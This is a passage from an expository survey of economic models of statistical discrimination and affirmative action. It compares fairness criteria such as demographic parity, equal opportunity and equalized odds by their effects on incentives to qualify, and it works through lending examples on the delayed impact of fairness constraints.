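In the last column, a permanent rule would preserve a 20-point qualification gap that a temporary one would close. Under the rule, employers keep accepting some failing results from group B to match group A's selection rate. Without it, they accept unclear results but not failing ones, which gives people in group B a stronger reason to qualify. A rule that led to a patronizing equilibrium may therefore still have done some good, and an auditor would also need to know whether group B's qualification rate had passed the level at which employers would be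 lenient without the rule.

### How often the failure occurs

The failure does not depend on the unusual assumption that a test has only three results. In Proposition 4, Coate and Loury let scores and costs vary smoothly and assume that, somewhere below the standard at which the incentive peaks, a higher standard would raise the selection rate. They prove that patronizing equilibria then exist for a range of rewards, employer payoffs and group sizes, so a slightly different reward or loss would not eliminate them. But equal treatment also remains possible, and the proof does not establish which of the two a labour market would reach.

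If a patronizing equilibrium exists for some size of group B, one also exists when group B is smaller. Employers under the rule act as if they paid a tax on each group A worker they select and received a subsidy for each group B worker. When group B is a tenth of the population, the subsidy per worker is nine times the tax. Employers therefore leave group A's standard almost unchanged and lower group B's a great deal.

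The adjustment is quite different when the groups are the same size. In the first example, employers lose 1.4 by rejecting a group A worker with an unclear result and 1.6 by accepting a group B worker with one. They would at first reject every group A worker with an unclear result and accept 15 of the 35 such workers in group B, expecting to select 24 percent of each group. Nobody who failed would get the job, but group A's selection rate would drop by 60 percentage points and its members would have much less reason to qualify.

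### Groups that start with different costs

So far, qualifying has been equally hard for both groups. Suppose instead that it is harder for group B, perhaps because its schools are worse. Employers then have no false or self-confirming stereotype to unlearn. Coate and Loury find that in this case even a modest preference, which only narrows the selection gap, can widen the gap in qualifications. This happens when both groups already face standards below the one that gives the strongest incentive to qualify. The preference lowers group B's standard, which discourages its members from qualifying, and slightly raises group A's, which encourages its members to qualify.

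If both groups face standards higher than the one that most encourages effort, the effect reverses and the gap in qualifications narrows. So a modest preference is more likely to encourage effort when a job is highly selective than when most applicants get it.

Coate and Loury show that when a self-confirming stereotype holds a group back, and employers still select some of its members, the standard employers set for the group must be higher than the one that would most encourage its members to qualify. Lowering the standard slightly therefore always strengthens their incentive to qualify, and lowering it does harm only if employers go too far.

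### When wages respond

Fang and Moro object that part of Coate and Loury's result follows from their assumption of fixed wages. Under that assumption, group B faces an easier standard at unchanged pay, so its members can only gain. Moro and Norman (2004), in *A general equilibrium model of statistical discrimination*, let wages adjust, so one group's skills weaken the other group's incentive to qualify. Firms in their model need workers for a complex task, which only qualified workers can do, and a simple task, which anyone can do. When more of group A qualifies, pay for the complex task falls relative to pay for the simple one.

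The resulting conflict of interest can be large. In one numerical example, Moro and Norman take two groups of equal size and a test that is right two times out of three. In the only equilibrium with equal treatment, 27 percent of each group qualifies, and the average worker's wage, net of the cost of qualifying, is 0.320. In a discriminatory equilibrium, 55 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B qualify, and the average net wages are 0.416 and 0.309. Moving to equality would lower group A's average by 0.096 and raise group B's by only 0.011. Group B could not bring about equality alone, because its incentive to qualify stays weak while group A invests so heavily.

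Moro and Norman (2003), in *Affirmative action in a competitive economy*, add a quota to a model of this kind. Like Coate and Loury, they find that discrimination may survive the quota, but also that the quota can lower the earnings of the group it is meant to help. Fang and Moro explain that competition ties the pay of each group's workers in the simple task to the pay of its least promising workers in the complex task. Under the quota, firms assign less promising group B workers to the complex task, so they pay group B workers in the simple task less than they produce, and group A workers in that task more than they produce. The larger pay difference between the two tasks also gives group B a stronger incentive to qualify, so its earnings may rise or fall overall.

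The dissertation *Statistical discrimination in the labor market*, which includes this study as a chapter, reports a result more favourable to quotas. Group B's incentive to qualify is stronger in every equilibrium under the quota than in the most discriminatory equilibrium without it. A quota could therefore improve on the worst starting point even if it failed to produce equality. Fang and Moro write that in this simple setting, a quota combined with equal average pay for both groups in each task would lead to equal treatment, but they are unsure that a government could easily carry out such a policy in a more complex economy.

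Preferences can also weaken a group's effort by giving it access to jobs that do not reward skill. Fang and Moro describe a 2006 model by Fang and Norman, prompted by Malaysia's decision in 1970 to reserve most well-paid public-sector jobs for Malays. Because those jobs paid skilled and unskilled workers the same, better access to them reduced the value of acquiring a skill. The excluded group ends up with higher average earnings than the favoured one under some conditions, one of which is that the test of skill identifies qualified workers less than three times in four.

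### When firms also have to invest

In the models so far, only workers invest. Craig and Fryer (2018), in *Complementary Bias*, also let firms invest in making the workplace suitable for a group, for example through flexible hours. Workers receive only a noisy signal of whether a firm has done so, and they apply only if the signal is good enough. Members of a pessimistic group therefore have two reasons not to qualify. They expect to face a high standard, and they expect to be unhappy in the job even if they get an offer. Firms in turn see little point in adapting the workplace for people who rarely apply and are rarely qualified.

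An equal-selection rule acts on only one side of this problem, and Craig and Fryer find that it can weaken firms' incentive to invest on the other. A firm's return on adapting its workplace depends on the profit it expects from the workers it attracts, and that profit falls if the rule makes the firm accept many unqualified people. In the failing example above, employers lose about 4 on average for every group B worker they meet, so none of them would pay to attract more. Once enough firms stop investing, workers stop too, and Craig and Fryer show that the group can stay at zero investment for as long as the rule is in force.

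Small groups are again at a disadvantage, this time because firms gain less from adapting a workplace for them. If adapting costs the same however many people benefit, the return shrinks with the group's share of the population, and no firm will invest for a very small group. Craig and Fryer also consider a stricter rule, which requires firms to hire each group in proportion to its population share rather than only make offers at equal rates. Firms that struggle to attract minority applicants then pursue them so aggressively that those workers have even less reason to qualify.

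These results require that firms' investments matter to workers. If the share of firms that adapt their workplaces hardly changes, the model behaves like Coate and Loury's, and the rule has to overcome only a stereotype about workers.

### How defenders of preferences reply

One reply is that the problem is demanding full equality at once. Fryer and Loury cite another model by Coate and Loury, in which employers are prejudiced and qualified minority workers outnumber the jobs employers offer them. Employers can meet a modest target by hiring from this surplus, which rewards people for qualifying. A very ambitious target exhausts the surplus, so employers begin to accept unqualified workers. Fryer and Loury therefore suggest starting with a modest target and raising it as the pool of qualified people grows.

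The failing example supports this reply, although its employers are not prejudiced. Suppose the government requires employers to select 44 percent of group B instead of 84 percent. They can comply by accepting every candidate with an unclear result and none who failed. Qualifying is then worth 0.8, so 80 percent of the next cohort qualifies, and employers will keep accepting candidates with unclear results even without a rule. Any first-year target between about 23 and 65 percent would raise the group's qualification rate above the 50 percent that employers require. A lower target would leave the incentive to qualify too weak, and a higher one would force employers to accept too many candidates who failed.

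A corrective penalty can have the same effect. Suppose employers pay a charge for each group B worker they are short of equal selection. If the charge is between 1.6 and 7, they will accept workers with unclear results, who cost them 1.6 each, but not workers who fail, who cost 7. The selection gap is still 40 points when employers set their standard, but the next cohort closes it. The government would need to know these costs fairly well, and a charge above 7 would bring back the patronizing equilibrium.

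Another objection is to Coate and Loury's assumption that a worker is either qualified or not. As Craig and Fryer note, Joseph Altonji and Rebecca Blank showed in 1999 that patronizing equilibria disappear if workers can choose any level of investment. This is a serious limitation, since people can usually study a little more or a little less, but some qualifications, such as a licence, are all or nothing.

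In *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022), an employer must promote one of two workers and decides how much attention to spend on finding out who is more productive. In one example, the first worker makes a high effort and is productive with probability 0.8, while the second makes a low effort and is productive with probability 0.6. The employer saves attention by treating the first worker as the default choice. It promotes him 98 percent of the time when he is more productive, 74 percent when the two are equally productive, and 9 percent when the second worker is more productive. High effort would raise the second worker's chance of promotion by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for the first. If effort is worthwhile for the larger gain but not the smaller, the first worker will make a high effort and the second a low one, which confirms the employer's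 habit.

In Echenique and Li's model, a quota that gives both workers an equal chance of promotion removes every discriminatory equilibrium and creates no patronizing one. They also show that discrimination can be the employer's most profitable equilibrium, so an employer who understood the problem might still prefer not to solve it. Unlike in Coate and Loury's setting, there is only one promotion to give, so the employer cannot promote the second worker more often without affecting the first worker's chances.

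Coate and Loury generally prefer to subsidise workers directly, but they defend an equal-selection rule in one extreme case, where employers select nobody from a group. A bonus for getting the better job is useless to a group whose members never get it, so affirmative action may be the only way to start getting them selected. Craig and Fryer's model makes this less certain, since people who expect a hostile workplace may not apply even when the standard is low.

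Supporters of preferences often add that successful members of a group act as role models, but this argument is weaker than it sounds. Fang and Moro discuss a model that Chung published in 2000, in which seeing someone from one's own group in a good job is evidence that investing in skills pays off. Once the government has announced a preference, however, people already know that their chances have improved, so they learn little from one more appointment. Role models matter more if they bring knowledge that others in the group can use.

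Fryer and Loury conclude that theory alone cannot determine whether preferences raise or lower effort. A preference may make skill less necessary, but it may also bring a job within reach for people who had thought it unattainable. They expect the result to depend on whether the preference raises the rewards of highly skilled members of the group more than those of less skilled ones. *Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment* (Cotton, Hickman and Price, 2016) provides evidence for the encouraging effect from a field experiment in which preferences raised average investment in skills.

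## Which fairness criteria keep the incentive to qualify equal?

The quota in Coate and Loury's failing example gave both groups the better job at the same rate, but it left group B with much less reason to qualify for it. In Coate and Loury's model, the strength of that reason depends on the true positive rate (TPR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the value of the job to a worker, ω:

reward for qualifying = ω × (TPR − FPR).

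Liu and colleagues apply the same formula to any rule, including machine-learned rules that combine many features. Two groups with the same distribution of costs have the same qualification rate whenever they face the same reward.

### What each criterion equalises

The table applies the formula to the failing example, in which ω is 1. Group A's figures are the same with and without the quota.

| | Group A | Group B without the quota | Group B under the quota |
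|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Selection rate | 84% | 9% | 84% |
| Share of selected workers who are qualified | 95% | 100% | 24% |
| Reward for qualifying | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Under the quota, employers satisfy demographic parity, because they select 84 percent of each group. They also satisfy equal opportunity, because every qualified worker gets the job. But qualifying is worth 0.8 in group A and only 0.2 in group B. Of the three criteria, only equalized odds would reveal this gap, because it alone compares false positive rates.

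Equal opportunity can also leave incentives unequal when the score is noisier for one group. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, and that qualified people score on average two standard deviations above unqualified people in group A but only one in group B. If an employer accepts 80 percent of the qualified people in each group, it will also accept 12 percent of the unqualified people in group A and 44 percent of those in group B. Qualifying then raises a person's chance of being accepted by 68 percentage points in group A and by 36 in group B.

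Another common criterion, predictive parity, requires that the same share of selected people be qualified in each group. The quota clearly violates it, with shares of 95 percent in group A and 24 percent in group B. But the original stereotype, without the quota, comes close to satisfying it, with shares of 95 and 100 percent, even though the incentive to qualify is more than twice as large in group A.

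Equalized odds requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same for each group, so the difference between the two rates is also the same. Komiyama and Shimao (2018), in *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome*, prove that equalized odds leads to equal qualification rates in every equilibrium of a model based on Coate and Loury's. Under either demographic parity or a colour-blind rule, which applies one standard to everybody regardless of group, some equilibria still have unequal qualification rates.

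Incentives may be equal but weak in both groups. Suppose the government imposes equalized odds in the failing example, when 80 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B are qualified. Employers must then treat unclear test results alike in both groups, and accepting them is profitable only if at least half of the whole workforce is qualified. If group A makes up more than 40 percent of the workforce, this condition holds, so employers accept unclear results from everyone and 80 percent of the next cohort qualifies in both groups. The government could then lift the rule without reopening the gap. If group A is smaller, employers reject all unclear results, and group A's qualification rate falls to 30 percent, the same as group B's. Equalized odds therefore works best when group B is a small minority, the case in which the quota did the most damage.

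### Equal error rates without a fairness goal

An institution may equalise true and false positive rates across groups even if it does not care about fairness. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) models a court that decides whom to convict from noisy evidence and aims only to minimise crime. The deterrent is the penalty multiplied by how much committing the crime raises a person's chance of conviction. That increase is the true positive rate (the share of guilty people convicted) minus the false positive rate (the share of innocent people convicted).

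The court can choose a separate rule for each group, so it makes this difference as large as possible in each by convicting whenever the evidence is more typical of guilty people than of innocent ones. Group differences in job prospects, gains from crime or the harm a conviction does don't change where the court should draw the line. If the evidence is equally informative about both groups, the court draws the same line for both and each error rate is the same for both groups, though their crime rates may still differ.

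The same reasoning applies to a licensing body that wants as many people as possible to become qualified. It would set one standard for everybody, at the score that is equally common among qualified and unqualified people, because the incentive to qualify is strongest there.

A profit-seeking employer instead accepts everyone whose probability of being qualified, judged partly by their group's qualification rate, exceeds a threshold. Jung and colleagues note that Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues had recommended this kind of policy, with one threshold on estimated risk for all groups. Coate and Loury's employers also follow such a policy when they sustain a stereotype, though it sounds even-handed. Jung and colleagues explain that a group's average helps to predict behaviour but is outside any individual's control, so a rule that relies on it gives individuals less reason to change what they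 do.

The result depends on the institution's goal. *Classification in Equilibrium* shows that a designer who wants the most accurate decisions may do best by rewarding low scores in one group, so that fewer of its members qualify and the group becomes easier to classify. In an extreme version of this, an employer in the failing example who rejected everybody would make no mistakes, because nobody would then qualify. The paper also identifies goals that rule out such perverse rules, such as requiring a minimum share of those selected to be qualified.

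### Equal costs, equal stakes and an equal chance of consideration

Komiyama and Shimao's theorem that equalized odds produces equal qualification rates requires both groups to value the job equally and have the same spread of costs, but the original score may be more informative about one group than the other. Jung and colleagues' theorem that deterrence alone produces equal error rates allows costs to differ between the groups, but requires the evidence to be equally informative about both.

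Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, examine equalized odds when the cost of complying with a requirement differs between groups. In their first example, this cost follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but it averages 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. People with a negative cost comply even without a reward, and they make up 50 percent of the first group and 16 percent of the second. Offering both groups a reward of 1 for complying raises these figures to 84 and 50 percent. No common reward can close the gap, because whatever its size, a larger share of the first group has costs below it.

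The remaining option is to change the stakes, which is Penn and Patty's term for the consequences of a decision. If the favourable decision is worth more to the second group, its members have a stronger reason to comply, and the two groups can comply at equal rates. Fines that rise with income are an example of unequal stakes. The drawback is that the same decision then has different consequences for different groups.

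Equalising compliance rates does not always require unequal stakes. If the first group's costs have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, a common reward of 2 brings compliance to 84 percent in both groups. But in another of the paper's examples, the only common stakes that equalise the rates penalise compliance, and 16 percent of each group then complies.

These cases bear on a conflict between fairness criteria. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and Alexandra Chouldechova proved that, outside special cases, an imperfect predictor cannot satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity when qualification rates differ between groups. The proofs take those rates as given. If incentives make the rates equal, the conflict disappears, but Penn and Patty stress that this may happen only because the groups face unequal stakes.

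Stakes may also differ between groups without anyone planning it. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, model candidates who compete for a limited number of places under identical criteria. Members of one group expect to gain less from being selected, for instance because they know of a pay gap, so they make less effort and win fewer places. In the failing example, if members of group B expected the better job to be worth a quarter less to them, 60 percent of them would qualify under equalized odds, compared with 80 percent of group A.

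The formula also assumes that the institution evaluates everyone. Jung and colleagues extend their model to police who inspect some groups more than others. The court still equalises error rates among the people police inspect, but the deterrent effect also depends on the chance of inspection. In hiring, if an employer reads every application from group A but only half of those from group B, the incentive to qualify is half as strong in group B, even if error rates are the same for the applications it reads.

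Finally, people must know roughly what rule they will face while they can still change their behaviour. Penn and Patty give tax compliance as an example that meets this condition and a past criminal record as one that does not.

### What a regulator can check in a stored model

Coate and Loury have doubts about enforcing a colour-blind rule. They ask, for example, how an outsider could judge whether a university had applied the same standard in two tenure decisions. This is much easier with a stored model, because a regulator can run the model on the same application twice, changing only the applicant's group, or run it on thousands of past applications and compare the results.

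A firm can also compare its model with alternatives, since retraining from a different random starting point can produce a model that is about as accurate but has a materially different effect on the groups. US law can hold a firm liable for failing to adopt a policy that serves the same business purpose with less harm to a protected group (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025, *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*).

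Error rates are easier to test than some older measures of discrimination. One traditional test compares how people who only just met the standard turned out in each group. Jung and colleagues point out that a regulator can rarely be sure who those people were, because the decision-maker may have used unrecorded information. Comparing error rates avoids this difficulty but not the problem of selective labels.

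Even if a regulator can now enforce a colour-blind rule, it may not have the effect Coate and Loury expected. They assumed that a given score means the same thing in both groups, which may not hold for a model trained on real data.

### When a shared score is less accurate for one group

Komiyama and Shimao give two examples of colour-blind rules that fail. In the first, unqualified members of the majority score 0 on average and qualified ones score 1, while in a very small minority the averages are 10 and 11. The spread around each average is the same. An employer who must use one standard for both groups will set it near 0.5 to suit the majority. Almost everyone in the minority then passes, qualified or not, so its members have no reason to qualify. A score that overrates a group can therefore reduce its members' incentive to qualify, just as a patronizing quota does.

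In the second example, the score is ten times noisier for one group. If the cutoff is halfway between the average scores of qualified and unqualified people, qualifying raises a person's chance of selection by 38 percentage points in the group with the less noisy score and by 4 percentage points in the other.

They then estimated how much this matters using data on 2,028 white and 782 Black respondents to the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows young Americans into adulthood. An imaginary employer wanted to hire people with a school grade average of at least 3.0 but could not see their grades, so it predicted them from other school records, attitudes and location. The predictions were more accurate for white respondents, perhaps because they made up most of the training data. The researchers set the rewards using actual income differences and calculated the best equilibrium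 under each policy.

| Policy | Gap in qualification rates | Total welfare per applicant | Employer's share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 9.8 points | $2,339 | $1,614 |
| Colour-blind | 8.8 points | $2,305 | $1,597 |
| Demographic parity | 12.8 points | $2,411 | $1,565 |
| Equalized odds | 0 points | $1,412 | $1,004 |

The colour-blind rule hardly changed the gap, and demographic parity widened it. Total welfare still rose slightly under demographic parity. Komiyama and Shimao attribute this rise to the stricter standard for white applicants, which gave those applicants more reason to qualify. Equalized odds removed the gap but reduced total welfare by 40 percent.

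This loss arises because equalized odds requires the employer to judge both groups equally well, and an employer that cannot judge Black applicants more accurately has to judge white applicants less accurately. In the earlier example with bell-curve scores, group B's noisier score can give its members an incentive of at most 38 points, so equalized odds limits group A to 38 points too. The employer could set group A's standard halfway between the two averages and randomly accept 78 percent of the people who reach it and 22 percent of those who do not. Compared with equal opportunity at a true positive rate of 80 percent, group A's incentive falls from 68 points to 38, and group B's rises only from 36 to 38.

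Jung and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off for a broad family of score distributions that includes the bell curve. If the score is more informative about one group, a court that equalises only the true positive rates, or only the false positive rates, can reduce total crime further than one that equalises deterrence. They suggest that unequal error rates should lead people to investigate why the evidence is worse for one group, and that constraining the final decision may be premature. The simulation fits this advice, since a more accurate score for Black applicants would allow equal incentives at a smaller loss.

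The welfare figures need some caution because Komiyama and Shimao assumed, rather than observed, how the surveyed students would respond to the imaginary employer's rule. They also gave both groups the same evenly spread costs, which guarantees a gap of zero under equalized odds.

### One rule for everybody or one for each group

If a score means different things in different groups, an employer could use a separate rule for each. Liu and colleagues study when this helps, using their model of an institution that adopts the most profitable rule each round, given the latest qualification rates.

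They first consider groups that the institution could judge perfectly, but only with a different rule for each. To illustrate, suppose a test is marked out of 100. In group A, qualified people score above 50 and unqualified people below. In group B the dividing line is 70, perhaps because its members get more coaching for the test. Scores are evenly spread on each side of the line, and the groups are the same size. The employer gains as much from accepting a qualified person as it loses from accepting an unqualified one. The job is worth 0.5 to each person, and the cost of qualifying is evenly spread between 0 and 1. There are then three shared cut-offs that the employer would have no reason to change once people had responded to them.

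| Shared cut-off | TPR and FPR in group A | TPR and FPR in group B | Group A qualified | Group B qualified | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% and 0% | 100% and 29% | 50% | 36% | Yes |
| 58 | 83% and 0% | 100% and 17% | 42% | 42% | No |
| 70 | 60% and 0% | 100% and 0% | 30% | 50% | Yes |

People who score between 50 and 70 are either qualified members of group A or unqualified members of group B. With a cut-off of 50, there are 20 qualified members of A in this range for every 18 unqualified members of B, so the employer gains by accepting them all. With a cut-off of 70, fewer people in group A qualify and more in group B do. There are then 12 qualified members of A in the range for every 14 unqualified members of B, so the employer gains by rejecting them all. Each cut-off therefore changes who qualifies in a way that makes that cut-off profitable, and each favours one group.

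At 58 the two numbers are equal, so the employer has no reason to prefer one cut-off in this range to another. If group A's qualification rate rose slightly, the employer would choose 50, and if it fell slightly, the employer would choose 70. Equalized odds is also stricter than equal incentives require. In this balanced equilibrium, qualifying adds 83 points to a person's chances in both groups, although both error rates differ between the groups. Jung and colleagues treat equal incentives as a separate fairness criterion, which they call equalizing disincentives.

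Liu and colleagues find the same pattern when the employer combines many features into one score and neither group has a built-in advantage, but the best way to weight the features differs between the groups. There are again two stable equilibria, each with the weights that suit one group, and an unstable one with compromise weights. The compromise produces equal error rates and equal qualification rates, but the employer earns less from it than from either of the others. Requiring equalized odds could hold the employer to the compromise, but if the government lifted the requirement, any small difference between the groups would start to grow. If accepting an unqualified person costs the employer more than it gains from a qualified one, no equilibrium is stable. The employer keeps switching to the rule that suits whichever group is less qualified, and that group then overtakes the other.

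Using a separate rule for each group solves the problem in both settings. With a cut-off of 50 for group A and 70 for group B, the employer makes no mistakes, and half of each group qualifies. Liu and colleagues prove that whenever a perfect rule exists for each group, separate rules lead every group to the highest qualification rate the reward can support, and leave no group less qualified than it would be under a shared rule. Separate rules are also the employer's most profitable choice, so it has no reason to abandon them. Here, allowing group-specific rules, where the law permits them, would close the gap that a colour-blind requirement would preserve.

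The advantage can reverse when no rule judges a group perfectly, because a group may then have several equilibria of its own. The failing example shows how. If group A makes up most of the workforce, a shared rule leads employers to accept unclear results from everybody, and both groups reach a qualification rate of 80 percent. If employers may use separate rules from the start, they reject unclear results from group B, whose rate then stays at 30 percent. Separate rules would do no harm if employers introduced them after a shared rule had already raised group B's rate to 80 percent. Liu and colleagues likewise find that the effect can depend on how many people in each group are qualified to begin with. (They also study subsidies for qualifying, which create a better equilibrium even when no perfect rule exists.)

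Simulations of more realistic conditions used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, grouped by race. In every group, the scores of people who later repaid overlapped heavily with those of people who defaulted, so no cut-off could separate them. The simulations treated the ability to repay as something people invest in, for example by working in a stable job. When the costs of that investment were evenly spread, replacing one rule for everyone with a separate rule for each group raised the qualification rates of white and Asian borrowers and lowered those of Black and Hispanic borrowers, in each case by less than three percentage points.

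The effect was much larger in simulations with only Asian and Hispanic borrowers, in which most people's costs lay close to one of two values. If the initial qualification rate was too low or too high, separate rules left one of the two groups far less qualified than a shared rule did. Liu and colleagues chose these costs to give one group several stable equilibria, so the result shows that the trap can occur with real score distributions, but not how common it is. They also assume that the lender knows how many of the people it refuses would have repaid, and that anyone who invests will repay. They acknowledge that a capable business owner may still default because of an economic shock.

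## When does being selected help a person, and when does it harm them?

In the models so far, people look ahead to the rule they will face and decide whether to qualify. But a loan also moves a borrower's credit score, whatever the borrower intended. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what fairness constraints do to a group through this channel alone. (The paper has the same lead author as the later work on separate rules for each group.)

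Their bank sees each applicant's score, x, which determines the chance ρ(x) that the applicant will repay. A loan changes the score of someone who starts at x by Δ(x) on average, and a refusal changes nothing. The effect on a group is then

average change in score = Σ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that the bank approves such a person, and Σ means adding up over all scores. The gap at issue is therefore one of later welfare, measured by credit scores. Liu and colleagues note that many of their results still hold if Δ(x) stands for some other change in well-being.

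### Two break-even points

Suppose that repaying adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes off 150. The expected change is

Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150,

so a borrower gains on average if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Suppose also that the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. Its expected profit is

ρ − 4(1 − ρ) = 5ρ − 4,

so it lends only to people whose chance is above 80 percent.

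For applicants between the two break-even points, a loan helps the borrower on average but loses the bank money. If an applicant has a 70 percent chance of repaying, a loan would raise their score by 7.5 points on average and cost the bank 0.5. Below a two-thirds chance, a loan would hurt both, costing the bank money and lowering the borrower's expected score.

Liu and colleagues assume that a bank always needs a higher chance of repayment to break even on a loan than the borrower needs to avoid an average drop in score, because a default costs the bank the whole amount lent while repayment earns it only the interest. Under this assumption, they prove that an unconstrained policy never lowers a group's average score. But the assumption may not hold for a lender that loses only as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, perhaps because it holds good collateral. That lender would lend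 to anyone with more than a 50 percent chance of repaying, including people whose scores would fall on average. In the earlier example of one bank and two groups, the bank and the borrower both broke even at a two-thirds chance of repayment, so no loan could raise a borrower's expected score while losing the bank money on average.

### How much lending is best for a group

Take 100 applicants from group B, 20 at each of five levels of risk. The bank always lends to the safest applicants first.

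| Chance of repayment | Average score change per loan | Bank's profit per loan | Selection rate if the bank lends down to this level | Average score change across group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 | 20% | +10.5 |
| 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 | 40% | +12 |
| 60% | −15 | −1 | 60% | +9 |
| 40% | −60 | −2 | 80% | −3 |
| 20% | −105 | −3 | 100% | −24 |

The last two columns show what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. It rises at first, then flattens and falls, because each additional loan goes to a riskier borrower than the one before.

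An unconstrained bank selects 20 percent of group B, and the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. Any selection rate between 20 and 50 percent raises the average more, and 40 percent raises it most. Between 50 and 75 percent, the average still rises, but by less than it would without a constraint. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm. Above 75 percent, the average falls, which they call active harm.

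The average doesn't show what happens to individuals. Even at the best rate of 40 percent, eight of the 40 borrowers default, and each loses 150 points.

### When demographic parity overshoots

Demographic parity ties group B's selection rate to group A's, so the rate need not be the one at which group B's outcome curve peaks. Suppose that in group A, 80 percent of applicants have a 90 percent chance of repaying and the rest have a 40 percent chance. Without a constraint, the bank approves 80 percent of group A. Under parity, it picks the most profitable common rate, which depends on the size of group B.

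| Group B's share of applicants | Common selection rate | Average score change, group A | Average score change, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | None (80% and 20%) | +42 | +10.5 |
| Less than a fifth | 80% | +42 | −3 |
| Between a fifth and a third | 60% | +31.5 | +9 |
| Between a third and a half | 40% | +21 | +12 |
| More than a half | 20% | +10.5 | +10.5 |

When group B is small, giving up profitable loans to group A costs the bank more than making bad loans to group B. The bank therefore keeps lending to group A at its usual rate and raises group B's rate to match. Liu and colleagues prove in general that if lending to group B at group A's usual rate would lower group B's average score, demographic parity causes active harm whenever group B is small enough. Coate and Loury's quota also did the most damage to small groups, but it did so by weakening incentives. In Liu and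 colleagues' model, demographic parity does harm even though nobody's effort changes.

Equal opportunity can overshoot too, though often by less. If group B makes up 18 percent of applicants, the bank approves 80 percent of each group under demographic parity. Under equal opportunity, it approves about 70 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B, which reaches 79 percent of those in each group who would repay. Group B's average score rises by 9 points under equal opportunity but falls by 3 under demographic parity. Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity is safer in this sense when the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that one is shifted downwards, the chance of repayment rises in a straight line with the score, and lending to everyone above group B's average would still raise its scores. They also found cases in which demographic parity helps and equal opportunity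 harms.

A penalty may do better than either. Suppose again that group B makes up 18 percent of applicants, and that for every 100 applicants the bank pays a fixed charge for each percentage point of difference between the two groups' selection rates. Raising group B's rate from 20 to 40 percent costs the bank 0.09 per point, and raising it from 40 to 60 percent costs 0.18. If the charge is between those two figures, the bank stops at 40 percent, the best rate for group B, and doesn't change its lending to group A. If the charge is above 0.36, the bank raises group B's rate to 80 percent. Liu and colleagues show that increasing a penalty's weight generally moves the bank from the unconstrained policy towards full parity, so the weight determines whether the group's selection rate ends up near the best rate for that group or beyond it.

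### When equal opportunity means fewer loans

Unlike demographic parity, equal opportunity can reduce lending to a group that the bank already selects at a lower rate. This happens when, without a fairness constraint, the bank would approve a smaller share of group B than of group A, but a larger share of the people who would repay in group B than in group A.

A different pair of groups, based on an example from Liu and colleagues, shows how. In group B, 80 of 100 people have a 90 percent chance of repaying, and 20 have a 10 percent chance. In group A, 90 of 100 have a 90 percent chance, and 10 have a 60 percent chance. The bank approves everyone with a 90 percent chance, which is 80 percent of group B and 90 percent of group A. But few of the people it refuses in group B would repay, so it misses only 2 of that group's 74 expected repayers. In group A, it misses 6 of 87. The true positive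 rates are therefore 97 percent for group B and 93 percent for group A.

Under equal opportunity, group A counts as the disadvantaged group here because its true positive rate is lower. To equalize the rates, the bank could lend to more of group A, losing 1 on each extra loan, or refuse some good borrowers in group B, losing the 0.5 each would bring in. The second option is cheaper if group B is a minority, so the bank cuts group B's approvals from 80 to about 77, and the group's average gain falls from 42 points to 40. The harm is small in this example, but it falls on the group that was already selected less often. This happens because group B is sharply divided between good and bad risks, which gives it a low selection rate but a high true positive rate.

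### What the credit-score data show

Liu and colleagues tested their results on the 2003 US credit scores also used in the later simulations of separate rules. They compared white and Black borrowers, weighted at 82 and 18 percent of the population. A borrower counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the following 18 to 24 months. They used the score changes above, 75 points up and 150 down, and tried two values for the bank's loss on a default.

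When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score, while equal opportunity and the unconstrained policy raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the policies lowered it. At that ratio, the bank breaks even only if an applicant has a 91 percent chance of repaying, so it lends cautiously to everyone, and equalizing the two groups' lending rates no longer requires it to approve Black applicants with such low scores. Liu and colleagues add that fairness criteria may do more good in this case, because the unconstrained bank refuses many people whom a loan would help.

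The scores and repayment rates in this experiment are real, but the 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and the conclusion depends on them. In the example with five levels of risk, if a default lowered a borrower's score by only 75 points, demographic parity at 80 percent would raise group B's average by 18 points instead of lowering it by 3, and the unconstrained policy would raise it by 12. To know whether a real constraint harms borrowers, we therefore have to measure how a default affects them.

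*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the paper as meant to show that positive discrimination can harm the groups it is supposed to help. This description is incomplete, because in the paper's model the same constraint can also improve on the unconstrained policy. The analysis covers only one round of lending, and the constraint's effects may differ over many rounds.

### When the score underrates a group

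So far the bank has known each applicant's true chance of repayment. Suppose instead that its scores for group B are too low. The score of 90 percent is correct for the safest of the five risk levels, but group B applicants at the other four levels are 15 percentage points more likely to repay than the bank believes. For example, those scored at 70 percent would repay 85 percent of the time.

The bank makes the same decisions as before, because it acts on what it believes. Without a constraint, it still approves 20 percent of group B, and the group's average still rises by 10.5 points. But demographic parity at an 80 percent approval rate, which seemed to lower that average by 3 points, now raises it by more than 17. Some of the extra loans are also profitable, because the bank was wrongly refusing people above its own break-even point.

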